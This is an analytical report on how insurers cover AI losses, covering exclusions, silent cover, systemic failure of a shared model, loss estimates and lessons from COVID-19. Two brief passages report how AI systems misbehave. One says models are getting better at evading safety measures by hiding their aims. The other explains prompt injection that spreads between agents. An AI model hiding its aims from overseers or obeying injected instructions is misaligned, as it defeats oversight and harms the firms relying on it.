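Most companies exposed to AI losses use AI but don't develop it. They can buy affirmative cover from a small group of insurers, under policies that explicitly cover AI losses. CSIS reports that the specialist insurer CFC wrote AI explicitly into seven of its product lines in June 2026. The reinsurer Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. Underwriters at Beazley ask applicants set questions about how they govern their AI.

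Policies vary widely in what they cover. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) lists several examples. Munich Re covers both developers and users for poor performance, invented answers, bias, privacy breaches, intellectual property violations and harmful content. AXA XL has an extension for firms that develop their own AI applications, which covers poisoned training data, unauthorised use of data and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Coalition covers security failures caused by AI and payments that staff make after fraudulent instructions, including deepfakes, which is much narrower than covering anything an AI system gets wrong. Two start-ups, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sell standalone AI policies.

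Limits of $25 million to $50 million are useful to a medium-sized firm with a faulty chatbot but small for a large bank. Suppose an AI tool wrongly rejects thousands of mortgage applicants and the bank owes them $80 million. If the bank's contract with the tool's supplier caps the supplier's liability at $2 million, and the bank's specialist policy pays the full $50 million, the bank must cover the remaining $28 million itself. CSIS argues that liability caps shift losses from developers to the businesses that use their models, and from those businesses to consumers.

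Some contracts shift losses back to the developer. According to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse someone else's losses without an upper limit. A developer that makes such promises to many customers could owe all of them after one failure, but its insurance would cover only a limited amount. Sellers also reports that Anthropic faces rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's leaders.

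### Exclusions and silent cover

Standard business policies provide far more insurance than the specialist market, and most of their wording predates generative AI. If a policy doesn't mention AI, any cover it gives for AI losses is called silent cover. For example, a factory's liability policy may cover injuries to visitors without mentioning the software that controls the factory's machines.

More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites a 23 April report by the news outlet The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damages from corporate policies.

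The best evidence on what the filings contain is *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, which the research institute RAND published on 16 September 2026. They read policy documents in SERFF, the electronic system insurers use to submit them to state regulators, and examined databases of AI incidents, records of federal lawsuits and state laws. Hinton reports that they sorted the market into insurers that exclude AI losses, insurers that cover them and insurers whose policies don't address them. The last group was the largest. An insurer can belong to different groups in different lines of business.

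Romanosky and Robinson identified the insurers with exclusions directly from the filings but inferred the silent group by elimination, so their estimate of that group is less certain. They found no standalone AI policies in the filings, but such policies may still be sold elsewhere. The filings cover the admitted market, where insurers hold a state licence and submit their policy forms for review. US firms often buy cover for new or unusual risks outside that market, from insurers that generally don't have to file their forms. The filings are therefore a poor guide to how much specialist cover exists, though they give a good picture of ordinary business insurance.

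The exclusions differ greatly in breadth. Verisk's ISO unit, which drafts standard wordings for the industry, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. ISO forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but the RAND researchers had no data on how many insurers had adopted the new exclusions. The insurer Berkley filed a much wider exclusion for some specialty lines. It applies to the use and development of AI, staff training, contracts with suppliers and public statements about AI. Under that wording, executives would have no cover if shareholders sued them for exaggerating what the company's AI could do or for disclosing too little.

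Insurers also don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. CSIS warns that exclusions could become the norm at the next round of renewals and that many firms would then treat AI as effectively prohibited, because business customers often refuse suppliers without insurance. In the worst case, it writes, the AI revolution could come to "a screeching halt". The number of filings doesn't establish that this would happen. The outcome would depend on how many insurers attach the exclusions, how broad the wording is and whether customers insist on AI cover. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, promotes independent verification of AI systems, and one of the paper's four recommendations is that governments license independent verifiers.

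CSIS and RAND also disagree about how far a policyholder can rely on a policy that doesn't mention AI. CSIS writes that people generally agree that today's policies cover AI. Romanosky and Robinson write that silence keeps cover possible but makes a dispute more likely. Their view is easier to defend, because a court would have to apply words whose drafters never considered AI. If a robot run by an older, non-generative system injured the factory's visitor, even a policy with the ISO exclusion might pay, since that exclusion names only generative AI. The insurer would normally have to prove that an exclusion applied, which EconoFact points out could be hard after a cyberattack, when nobody may know whether a person or an AI model wrote the malware.

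Silent cover could expose much more capital than all the affirmative policies combined. If 10,000 firms each had a silent policy with a $10 million limit, the limits would add up to $100 billion. No insurer set that money aside for AI or charged for the risk, so the total isn't evidence that insurers are willing to cover AI. The money could still go to victims, though every exclusion reduces the amount available. Exclusions protect insurers from losses they haven't priced, but leave those losses with the people harmed or the companies they sue.

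### The argument that a market will form

The market in early 2026 may be a poor guide to the market in 2030. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that AI insurance would develop much as cyber insurance did. In the 1990s, insurers also lacked data on computer crime and excluded it from general policies. CSIS describes the same path, from narrow exclusions in the late 1990s to a standalone specialty market in the 2010s, and says the new AI insurers are following it closely.

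Given this history, the AI exclusions filed by more than 60 insurers are compatible with a growing market as well as a shrinking one. A firm has little reason to pay for a second policy while it believes that its general policy covers AI. Removing AI from the general policy creates demand for specialist cover and lets specialist insurers charge for the risk.

The history of cyber insurance also suggests caution. The market took roughly 20 years to mature, while AI models change within months. According to CSIS, the market matured without developing ways to verify clients' security. More frequent incidents gave cyber insurers data, but EconoFact expects past AI losses to be a weak basis for modelling the most important future ones.

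In the data that Romanosky and Robinson collected, 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits in one database (60%) concerned intellectual property or improper training, and 599 of 713 public incidents in another (84%) involved misinformation and deepfakes. Insurers can learn from these records how often authors sue and how often fraudsters imitate an executive's voice. But the records contain almost no information for pricing an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, and collecting ten times as many of them would not help.

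Underwriters can test a model before insuring it, which could partly make up for the lack of a claims history. But according to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety measures, for instance by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If the developer struggles to measure this danger, an insurer would have trouble assessing it too.

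In a July 2026 report, a coalition led by AIUC judged that coverage limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030. AIUC is a start-up that sells AI insurance and would profit from a larger market. Trout is a research fellow there.

The forecast is somewhat plausible, because insurers have the capital and a motive to use it. Going from $300 million in late 2025 to $3 billion in late 2030 would take growth of about 58% a year, but from a very small base. A $3 billion limit would have been enough to pay Anthropic's copyright settlement twice.

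But several developers would want such limits at the same time. Five policies of $3 billion each would total $15 billion, more than twice the $5 billion to $7 billion that the market might commit to a new peril in its first seasons. An insurer that covered all five developers could not assume that their losses were independent. Romanosky and Robinson describe a "legal shock", in which a court ruling or enforcement action makes a widespread practice grounds for claims against many companies at once. For example, a ruling against a common way of collecting training data could lead to claims on all five policies.

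The table compares the limits with Anthropic's settlement and with a $100 billion loss, assuming that the policy applies and pays in full.

| Cover | Limit | Share of a $1.5 billion settlement | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy, lower maximum | $25 million | 1.7% | 0.025% |
| Specialist AI policy, higher maximum | $50 million | 3.3% | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's reported cover in October 2025 | Up to $300 million | 20% | 0.3% |
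| Assumed limit for one developer in 2030 | $3 billion | 100% | 3% |

Abraham and Sharkey may well be right that a market will form, and AIUC may be right about its size. Developers could then insure most of the lawsuits they face now. Neither argument extends to catastrophic losses. After a $100 billion disaster, a developer with a $3 billion policy would still have to pay $97 billion from its own funds. Cyber insurance, the precedent the optimists rely on, has had nearly three decades to grow, and S&P still sees a wide gap between cyber losses and cover.

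## One widely used AI model fails everywhere at once

Insurers have never had to pay for an AI model that failed at thousands of firms in the same week. But they have spent years modelling similar events, such as malware that spreads between companies and outages at the few companies that provide most cloud computing. They estimate that claims from one such event could reach tens of billions of dollars, which the industry could pay. The damage to the affected firms and the wider economy could be many times larger, and most of it would be uninsured.

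### How one failure reaches thousands of firms

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an AIUC-led report, considers coverage limits in the billions to be achievable by 2030 and describes how AI losses could accumulate. It focuses mainly on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight, for instance by placing orders or moving money.

The most direct way for many firms to fail at once is through a defect in a foundation model they all use. Three suppliers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, serve over 80% of deployments. If they shared that 80% equally, a defect at one would reach about 27% of all deployments. Losses would also depend on how each firm uses the model, since a firm that uses it to draft emails has much less to lose than one that lets it pay suppliers.

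The trouble may start without a bug or an attack. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A provider can also withdraw a model that works well. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk modelling firm CyberCube, gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. Customers had it for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal, and it returned on 1 July with new safeguards.

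Trout and colleagues see two things that limit the damage. Each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup with a rival provider. Backups help most in an outage, because everyone notices it. But agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results. If an agent misclassified invoices at 10,000 firms for three months, the firms would have no reason to switch to the backup until someone found the errors.

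A backup model from a second developer may also depend on the same cloud provider as the main model, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking on which agents run. Popular applications are another shared point of failure. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have leaked customer records. Security researchers, rather than criminals, found most of the known flaws of this kind.

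Some weaknesses belong to the technology as a whole. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or email, and an AI agent that reads them may obey. The instructions can tell the agent to pass them on to other agents, so an attack could spread from one provider's models to another's. So far, this kind of self-spreading attack has appeared only in research demonstrations. Developers rebuild much of their software every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to do harm than asbestos had.

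Agents could cause losses together even when none of them is defective, just as trading programs can make prices collapse within minutes by reacting to one another's sales. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. The remaining routes involve no malfunction. One is a legal shock of the kind Romanosky and Robinson describe. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Another is a new model that raises everyone's risk because it is better at hacking than the last one.

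Insurers can see little of a client's dependence on an AI model from outside the company. Laux and colleagues point out that a scan of a company's systems may show that it uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon on the consequence, which is that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one client but can't readily price a provider's mistake that hits many clients at once.

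### What real incidents cost insurers

Estimates of these events measure three different things. Direct damage is what the affected firms lose, including lost profit, repairs and any compensation they owe. Insured loss is the part of the direct damage that insurers pay. Lost output is the fall in production across the whole economy, including at firms the failure did not directly affect, and is usually added up over several years.

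The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. S&P Global (2025) puts insurers' share at more than $3 billion, or around 30%. The attack showed insurers how many cyber losses could fall under policies not written with malware in mind. Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, then required that by 2020 all property reinsurance treaties explicitly cover or exclude cyber losses. Insurers would therefore probably pay a smaller share of the damage if a similar attack happened again.

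On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled Windows computers running its software. This is the closest precedent for a bad update to an AI model, because customers received the fault automatically from a supplier they trusted. *Cyber's great contradiction* (Araullo) cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion, while insured losses reached only $300 million to $1.5 billion. CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

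Araullo's figures imply an insured share of 6% to 28%. The true share is probably lower, because the $5.4 billion leaves out firms too small for the Fortune 500. If the worldwide damage was $20 billion, in line with the "tens of billions" mentioned earlier, insurers paid at most 7.5% of it.

Loss figures for cloud outages are also hard to compare because they measure different things. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion. Business Wire carried a CyberCube estimate of $38 million to $581 million for an outage at Amazon's cloud business, but that estimate counts only insurance losses.

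AI played a different part in the PHP flaws of October 2026, which researchers reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP is a programming language that runs roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known, and the two flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, but Amazon had seen attempts to exploit the flaws four days earlier, according to Hinton's *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (2026). There were soon millions of attempts. Claims Journal's *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns* (2026) describes the rush to update websites around the world.

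By 4 November insurers had received few claims. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer of the cyber insurer Coalition, expects claims to arrive weeks after the attacks. His company gains when clients take the threat seriously, but a delay is plausible because intruders may wait before they steal data or demand a ransom. Jones (2026) reported in *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* that a systemic event could bring billions of dollars in claims, more than current risk models allow for.

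On the evidence so far, PHP was a near miss, and much of that was luck in who found the flaws and what they did next. Criminals with the same AI tools could have kept the flaws secret and had weeks, instead of days, before anyone began to patch.

### Estimates of the insured loss

*Triple threat* (Georgiou, 2024) gives the most transparent estimate, using a model that Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re built together. The modellers simulated three malware attacks on an imaginary portfolio of 20,000 insurance risks resembling the cyber market by region, industry and size. For each company hit, they estimated the profit lost per day of outage, added the costs of investigation and recovery, and applied the terms of the policy. They also counted attacks that only partly succeeded and losses at companies whose suppliers went down. They then scaled the result up to a market that collects $14 billion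 a year in premiums.

| Attack | How it causes losses | Share of annual premiums | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software supply chain | Customers install compromised software from a supplier | 200% | $28.0 billion |
| Self-spreading malware | The malware moves between companies by itself | 247% | $34.6 billion |
| Targeted industries | It hits companies that rely on industrial control systems | 92% | $12.9 billion |

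The modellers chose inputs close to the upper bound of what they thought technically possible and did not assign probabilities. They concluded that the market would survive. Araullo reports a figure from the same three firms' modelling of 100% of premiums for a single malware event, which doesn't match the two larger results in the original paper. The market now collects $16 billion in premiums, 247% of which would be about $40 billion.

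Commercial models give similar amounts, but their results differ from one another. Carrier Management (2023) reports that Guy Carpenter ran three of them and got a 1-in-200-year loss of $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. For a 1-in-50-year event, which modellers should understand better, the highest result ($24.4 billion) was more than four times the lowest ($5.5 billion). A reinsurance executive quoted in Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake* said a single event could cost reinsurers alone $30 billion to $50 billion.

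All of these amounts are well below the $100 billion to $300 billion that insurers might be able to pay for one event without mass insolvency. They are also small compared with the insured loss needed to meaningfully change the direction of property insurance prices, which Gallagher Re estimated in April to be at least $115 billion to $125 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Dollar estimates for AI itself are much scarcer. Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six categories, from copyright disputes to failures in the AI supply chain, but put no amount on any of them. CyberCube's *AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* was still urging catastrophe modellers to begin including dependence on AI. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a similar warning about flaws in shared models, also without a figure.

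Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, prompted CyberCube to estimate the odds of a bad year in cyber insurance. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives a 25% chance that the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, will end the year 10 points above plan. It puts the chance of a 20-point rise at 10% and of a 30-point rise in the low single digits. On $16 billion of premiums, those rises would cost $1.6 billion, $3.2 billion and $4.8 billion. Even the largest is well below the losses in *Triple threat*, so a bad year of separate attacks would be much easier to absorb than one attack that reached everyone.

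### From direct damage to lost output

The estimates in trillions measure lost output. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years, $1.1 trillion of it in the United States. That is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities. The mildest would cost $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion. Lloyd's gives the three versions probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% over five years, or 3.94% together, from which the expected loss follows:

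3.94% × $3.5 trillion ≈ $138 billion

Lloyd's rounds this to $140 billion. It also labels the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, but the 3.32% chance it gives over five years is roughly once in 150 years. On Lloyd's own assumptions, the true odds could therefore be about five times higher than 3.32%. None of these figures is an insured loss. Cyber insurers had collected just over $9 billion in premiums the year before, and their policies don't pay a restaurant for customers it loses in a recession.

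Trout and colleagues similarly argue that an AI disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. In their view, insurers would withdraw cover, firms would stop adopting AI, regulators would clamp down and investors would pull out. They reason by analogy with cyber scenarios and have not modelled an AI disaster of this kind.

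Elsewhere in their report they take US output to be $30 trillion a year. On that basis, the low end of "several trillion" would be a modest fraction of five years' production:

$3 trillion ÷ (5 × $30 trillion) = 2%

A loss of 2% is conceivable, but it would take $30 of lost output for every dollar of direct damage. The ratio was much lower in the report's own precedent, the September 11 attacks. The report puts the lives and property lost at $56 billion in today's money and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion, less than three times as much. In the Lloyd's scenario, the United States bears about 31% of the loss. At that share, its loss would reach $5 trillion only in the most extreme version, which Lloyd's gives a 0.12% probability.

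The best argument for a higher ratio is the economy's dependence on AI investment. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT was released. An accident that ended the AI boom could do far more harm than the direct damage. Several trillion dollars is a reasonable guess at the cost of an accident followed by a crash, but it is probably much too high for the accident alone.

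### One failure, worked through

Suppose that a provider sends out a flawed update to its most popular model, and a quarter of the 400,000 firms running agents on that model suffer a loss. This scenario borrows the one-quarter figure from a survey about malware. Araullo (2025), in *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*, reports that experts in the survey thought a major malware event could affect 25% of the world's systems.

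The loss at each firm follows the method in *Triple threat*. Take a firm with revenue of $200,000 a day, half of which stops for ten days, a profit margin of 40%, and $600,000 of investigation and recovery costs:

loss per firm = $200,000 × 50% × 40% × 10 + $600,000 = $1 million

Most firms are smaller than this one, which earns $73 million a year. In the *Triple threat* portfolio, 83% of firms had revenue of $10 million or less. But a few very large firms with losses in the tens or hundreds of millions would raise the average loss. The example assumes that 10% of losses are insured, because a Geneva Association study cited by Araullo found that about 90% of cyber losses are uninsured.

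direct damage = 400,000 × 25% × $1 million = $100 billion

insured loss = $100 billion × 10% = $10 billion

The direct damage is the same as in the AIUC-led report's case, but insurers would owe only about $10 billion. That is 0.5% of the industry's $2 trillion pool and a tenth of the low end of the $100 billion to $300 billion range. Trout and colleagues also expect private insurers to cope, with some strain, with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. But $10 billion is still 1.4 to 2 times the $5 billion to $7 billion that the market might knowingly commit to a new peril, and insurers would owe much of it under policies that never mentioned AI.

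The result is the product of the assumptions, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Some assumptions could be further off than others. The table changes one assumption at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 400,000 firms hit | 5% | 50% | $2 billion to $20 billion |
| Loss per firm | $600,000 (no outage) | $3 million (60-day outage) | $6 billion to $30 billion |
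| Insured share | 1% | 30% | $1 billion to $30 billion |

The experts in the malware survey saw no plausible event that would affect more than 50% of systems. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, cites an estimate that cyber insurance covers only 1% of worldwide cyber losses. Insurance covered 30% of the losses from the NotPetya attack.

The insured share matters most to insurers because it could change their bill thirtyfold. It does not change the direct damage, which stays at $100 billion however the firms and their insurers divide it. For victims as a group, the number of firms the failure reaches matters more. That number also mattered more than duration in the *Triple threat* model, where insured losses rose by 50% when an attack hit 50% more companies. Outages that lasted 50% longer had a smaller effect because policies cap what each company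 can claim.

With all three assumptions at their high values, the direct damage would be $600 billion and the insured loss $180 billion. Insurers as a whole might survive a loss of that size, although those with the most AI exposure could fail. It would require a two-month outage at 200,000 firms and an insured share similar to NotPetya's, which exclusions are making less likely.

### When insurers' investments fall too

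A failure that hurt confidence in AI would also hit the shares and bonds that insurers hold to pay claims. Trout and colleagues argue that no insurer could fully escape this, including one that had never covered an AI risk. An insurer's capital is thinner than its assets, so a modest fall in asset prices takes a larger bite out of capital. Consider an insurer with $10 billion of assets and $6 billion of liabilities:

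capital before = $10 billion − $6 billion = $4 billion

Now suppose that the failure adds $1 billion of claims and cuts the value of its assets by 10%:

capital after = $9 billion − $7 billion = $2 billion

The insurer has lost half its capital, and only half of that loss came from claims.

Across the industry, investment losses could easily exceed the claims. If the $2 trillion pool shrank by 7%, as US insurers' surplus did in 2022, the loss would be $140 billion, or 14 times the $10 billion of claims in the example. That would also be more than the low end of the $100 billion to $300 billion range, which assumes investments hold their value.

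The comparison with 2022 may be too pessimistic. Rising interest rates pushed down both shares and bonds that year, whereas a collapse in AI shares might lead central banks to cut rates, which would raise bond prices. Insurers also survived 2022, even with the losses from Hurricane Ian. The danger is greater for an insurer that has to sell assets at the bottom of the market to pay claims, because selling turns a temporary fall into a permanent loss.

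### Exclusions and low limits

Insurers could avoid or reduce these losses by excluding failures of shared models and keeping coverage limits low. Trout and colleagues call both tools blunt but effective. They advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now, because these failures are an accumulation risk that nobody can yet insure.

In the worked example, if such exclusions reduced the insured share from 10% to 1%, insurers would pay $1 billion instead of $10 billion. The affected firms would bear $99 billion instead of $90 billion, and the direct damage would still be $100 billion.

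Low policy limits protect insurers less reliably when one failure triggers thousands of policies at once, because the limits add up. The specialist market is safe from such losses today mainly because it has sold so few policies.

For policyholders, limits matter most when an event is worse than expected. Suppose the insured 10% in the example are 10,000 firms, each with a $1 million limit, and the outage lasts 60 days instead of ten. Direct damage rises from $100 billion to $300 billion. Insurers still pay $10 billion, so the uninsured part grows from $90 billion to $290 billion.

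Exclusions work only where insurers have added them and can enforce them. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, according to Trout and colleagues. They also warn that an insurer can't enforce an exclusion for upstream failures unless the client's systems keep records good enough to trace the loss to the model. In the months after a large failure, thousands of firms and their insurers could argue over whose software went wrong.

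Firms without insurance have few other ways to recover their losses, because AI suppliers' contracts often cap the suppliers' liability. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, reportedly had no cyber insurance when hackers attacked it on 31 August 2025, and it made no cars in September. S&P Global observes that the year's cyberattacks did little harm to the insurance market, partly because some of the losses were uninsured.

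Exclusions also don't protect an insurer's investments. If tens of thousands of uninsured firms cut jobs, miss loan payments or close, the shares and bonds that insurers own lose value. If insurers then rushed to exclude AI from their policies, they could deepen the slowdown, as they did by withdrawing terrorism cover after September 11.

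## A pandemic-sized loss and the lesson of COVID-19

Trout's 2026 essay includes help for bioterrorists among the dangers of AI. In the usual scenario, an AI system gives people who want to start a pandemic expertise they would otherwise lack. COVID-19 is the best guide to what such a pandemic would cost insurers, because a restaurant that has to close loses the same income whether the virus is natural or engineered. Insurers got through COVID-19 mainly because they had never agreed to cover most of the economic loss. Their announced losses were about $44 billion, roughly 1% of the world output that forecasters expected to disappear in 2020.

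### No unaffected group to pay

Spreading risk across industries and regions works only if most policyholders avoid large losses in any given year. In 2020 restaurants, airlines and theatres around the world lost income within weeks of each other, and so did many of the firms whose premiums would normally have covered those losses.

*An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Geneva Association, compares a World Bank forecast that the world would lose $4.5 trillion of output in 2020 with insurers' premiums. Property and casualty insurers worldwide collected about $1.6 trillion a year. At most $30 billion of that was for business interruption insurance, which replaces the income a firm loses while it cannot operate.

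$4.5 trillion ÷ $1.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.8 years of all property and casualty premiums

$4.5 trillion ÷ $30 billion a year = 150 years of business interruption premiums

Lost output is only a rough stand-in for firms' insurable losses, as Schanz and colleagues acknowledge, and government aid made up part of what firms lost. The comparison also treats a rare bill as if it came every year. Industry experts cited in the report expect a major pandemic once in 30 to 40 years, which gives an average cost of:

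$4.5 trillion ÷ 40 years ≈ $113 billion a year

$4.5 trillion ÷ 30 years = $150 billion a year

That is 7% to 9% of property and casualty premiums, which is a heavy but conceivable charge. But the pandemic might arrive in the first year, when insurers would have collected $150 billion and would owe $4.5 trillion. Capital would have to cover the difference, and Schanz and colleagues put the capital of the world's property and casualty insurers at about $1.6 trillion. For an engineered pandemic, the average itself is doubtful, because records of natural outbreaks are little help in estimating how often someone will cause one on purpose.

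A US insurers' association estimated that lockdowns cost American firms with fewer than 100 employees $255 billion to $431 billion a month. If US insurers had to pay for losses at that rate, the $1.3 trillion surplus they held in mid-2026 would run out in three to five months, leaving nothing for other claims, such as those for fires or car crashes.

Governments also determine much of the loss by choosing which businesses to close and for how long. Insurers cannot model those decisions from the biology of a virus. Schanz and colleagues add that governments might misuse private capital if insurers paid for the closures.

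### What insurers paid

The broker Howden calculated the $44 billion by adding up the losses that companies had announced by the end of September 2021. Gallin (2022), in *COVID-19 the third costliest catastrophe event for re/insurers, says Howden*, notes that only Hurricane Katrina and the September 11 attacks had cost insurers more. Early warnings had been of losses of $100 billion. According to Howden's *Times are a changin* (2022), companies announced more than $35 billion of the losses in 2020, about 90% of them in property and casualty insurance. In the first nine months of 2021, they announced another $1.2 billion in property and casualty insurance and $5.5 billion in life insurance.

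These are the companies' estimates and include large reserves for claims nobody had yet filed. A separate tally, Reinsurance News' *COVID-19 insurer & reinsurer loss reports*, comes to $37.4 billion and may count some losses twice, once at the insurer and again at its reinsurer.

Life insurers probably lost more than Howden's count suggests. US death benefits rose from $73.7 billion in 2019 to $85.5 billion in 2020 and $94.5 billion in 2021, according to S&P Global. Over those two years, US insurers paid $32.6 billion more than they would have at the 2019 rate, while Howden's figures imply only about $9 billion of life losses worldwide. The gap is large, though some of the increase would have happened without a pandemic and Howden stopped counting before the last quarter of 2021.

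Life policies generally don't exclude pandemics, so life insurers would also pay for many deaths in an engineered one. Schanz and colleagues cite a model in which a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu causes 1.9 million excess deaths in the United States and costs US life insurers about a quarter of their surplus. Very few insurers would be at greater risk of failing. They would lose half their surplus if 4.3 million people died, which the report gives as 13% of the population, although its own figures work out to 1.3%. An engineered pathogen could be deadlier than the 1918 flu.

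Business interruption insurance, which many owners expected to help them, paid very little in the United States. GAO's *Pandemic Risk* (2023), a report by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, explains why. At the end of 2019, about 98% of these policies required physical loss or damage, such as a fire, before they would pay. About 83% also excluded viruses, using exclusions that had spread after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Policyholders filed about 210,000 claims between January and November 2020, and insurers paid about 3,600 of them:

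3,600 × $115,000 on average ≈ $414 million

GAO rounds the total to $420 million. Insurers paid more readily on other kinds of cover. The organisers of American college sports received $270 million for cancelled championships, and workers' compensation insurers paid more than $1.1 billion for employees who caught the virus.

By October 2023 policyholders had brought 2,389 court cases over refused pandemic claims. Most concerned business interruption cover. Federal appeals courts had sided with insurers in the latest ruling of every such case, though state appeals courts in Vermont, Pennsylvania and California had each ruled for a policyholder at least once. Howden found that insurers mostly won even where the policy had no virus exclusion, which suggests that the requirement for physical damage protected them more than virus exclusions did. The same requirement could defeat claims for income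 lost when an AI model fails, since a chatbot can give a wrong answer without causing physical damage.

Insurers tightened their policy wording anyway. Some extended exclusions to any communicable disease or microorganism, in any line of insurance. Event cancellation cover for disease mostly disappeared or became expensive, with lower limits. Schernberg writes that most business interruption policies now exclude pandemic losses entirely. A firm would therefore have little cover for a pandemic that AI helped to cause, even if its policies had no AI exclusion.

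### Putting a price on a million deaths

Besides the losses from closed businesses, families of people who died could sue an AI developer for wrongful death if they could show that its system contributed and that it was legally responsible for what the attackers did. Courts usually start from the income and support the family has lost. Depending on the state, they may add money for grief or lost companionship, and punitive damages for serious misconduct. Awards vary enormously. The Florida verdict against Tesla was more than $240 million after one fatal crash, while the family of a retired person with no dependants might receive very little.

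Regulators use a more uniform figure, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They derive it from what people give up for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the US Department of Transportation updates each year, currently uses that figure for analyses in 2025 dollars.

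1,000,000 deaths × $14.2 million = $14.2 trillion

$14.2 trillion ÷ $800 billion of reinsurance capital ≈ 18

A million deaths would thus cost about 18 times the capital of all the world's reinsurers, and seven times the combined $2 trillion that they and US insurers hold. On the same valuation, reinsurers' entire capital would cover about 56,000 deaths. The $100 billion to $300 billion that the industry might pay for one event without mass insolvency would cover 7,000 to 21,000.

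No insurer would owe $14.2 million per death, however. The official value guides spending on preventing deaths, and courts don't use it to set damages. If awards averaged an assumed $1 million, the total would be $1 trillion, still more than reinsurers have. The total would fall to between $100 billion and $300 billion only if the average award were $100,000 to $300,000, a few years' pay for an American worker.

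Policy limits would cap insurers' payments far below any of these totals. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover in 2025, which would provide $300 for each of a million deaths. A developer with $131 billion in cash, as Anthropic has, could add $131,000 per death if it paid out all of that cash. Liability insurers could easily absorb their share, but most of the families' losses would go uncompensated.

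### Why the public schemes stalled

Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for the response to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, of which $1.2 trillion went to small businesses as loans and grants. Meanwhile, insurers, their customers and members of Congress drew up plans to cover losses from the next pandemic. Insurance associations wanted the government to carry all the risk. A House bill of May 2020, loosely modelled on the federal terrorism insurance programme, would have split losses between insurers and the government. One large insurer proposed separate programmes for firms above and below 500 employees, and another proposed letting insurers choose how much risk to keep. The Geneva Association grouped the options into direct insurance by the state, state reinsurance, social insurance and aid after the event.

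Congress adopted none of the plans. Legislators in 16 states and Puerto Rico introduced bills to make insurers pay for COVID-19 under existing policies, in some cases by retroactively cancelling exclusions, but none passed.

Insurers had little to contribute. Some told GAO that the industry could bear 1% to 5% of a loss on the scale of the small-business aid:

1% to 5% × $1.2 trillion = $12 billion to $60 billion

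On those estimates, taxpayers would have carried at least 95% of such a loss. One insurer's proposal let insurers keep 0%, 5% or 10% of the risk, which would have left taxpayers with at least 90%. Supporters of the plans disagreed about whether to require insurers to take part. Some thought insurers would otherwise leave after the first loss, while two large reinsurers and three associations opposed any requirement. Insurers doubted that they could process millions of claims in a few weeks. In 2022 and 2023, two of the associations behind the plan for the government to carry all the risk told GAO that they now preferred aid outside insurance.

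Demand was doubtful too. In 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re, the broker Marsh and the disease modelling firm Metabiota launched PathogenRX, which covered income lost in an outbreak even without physical damage, but they sold only one policy.

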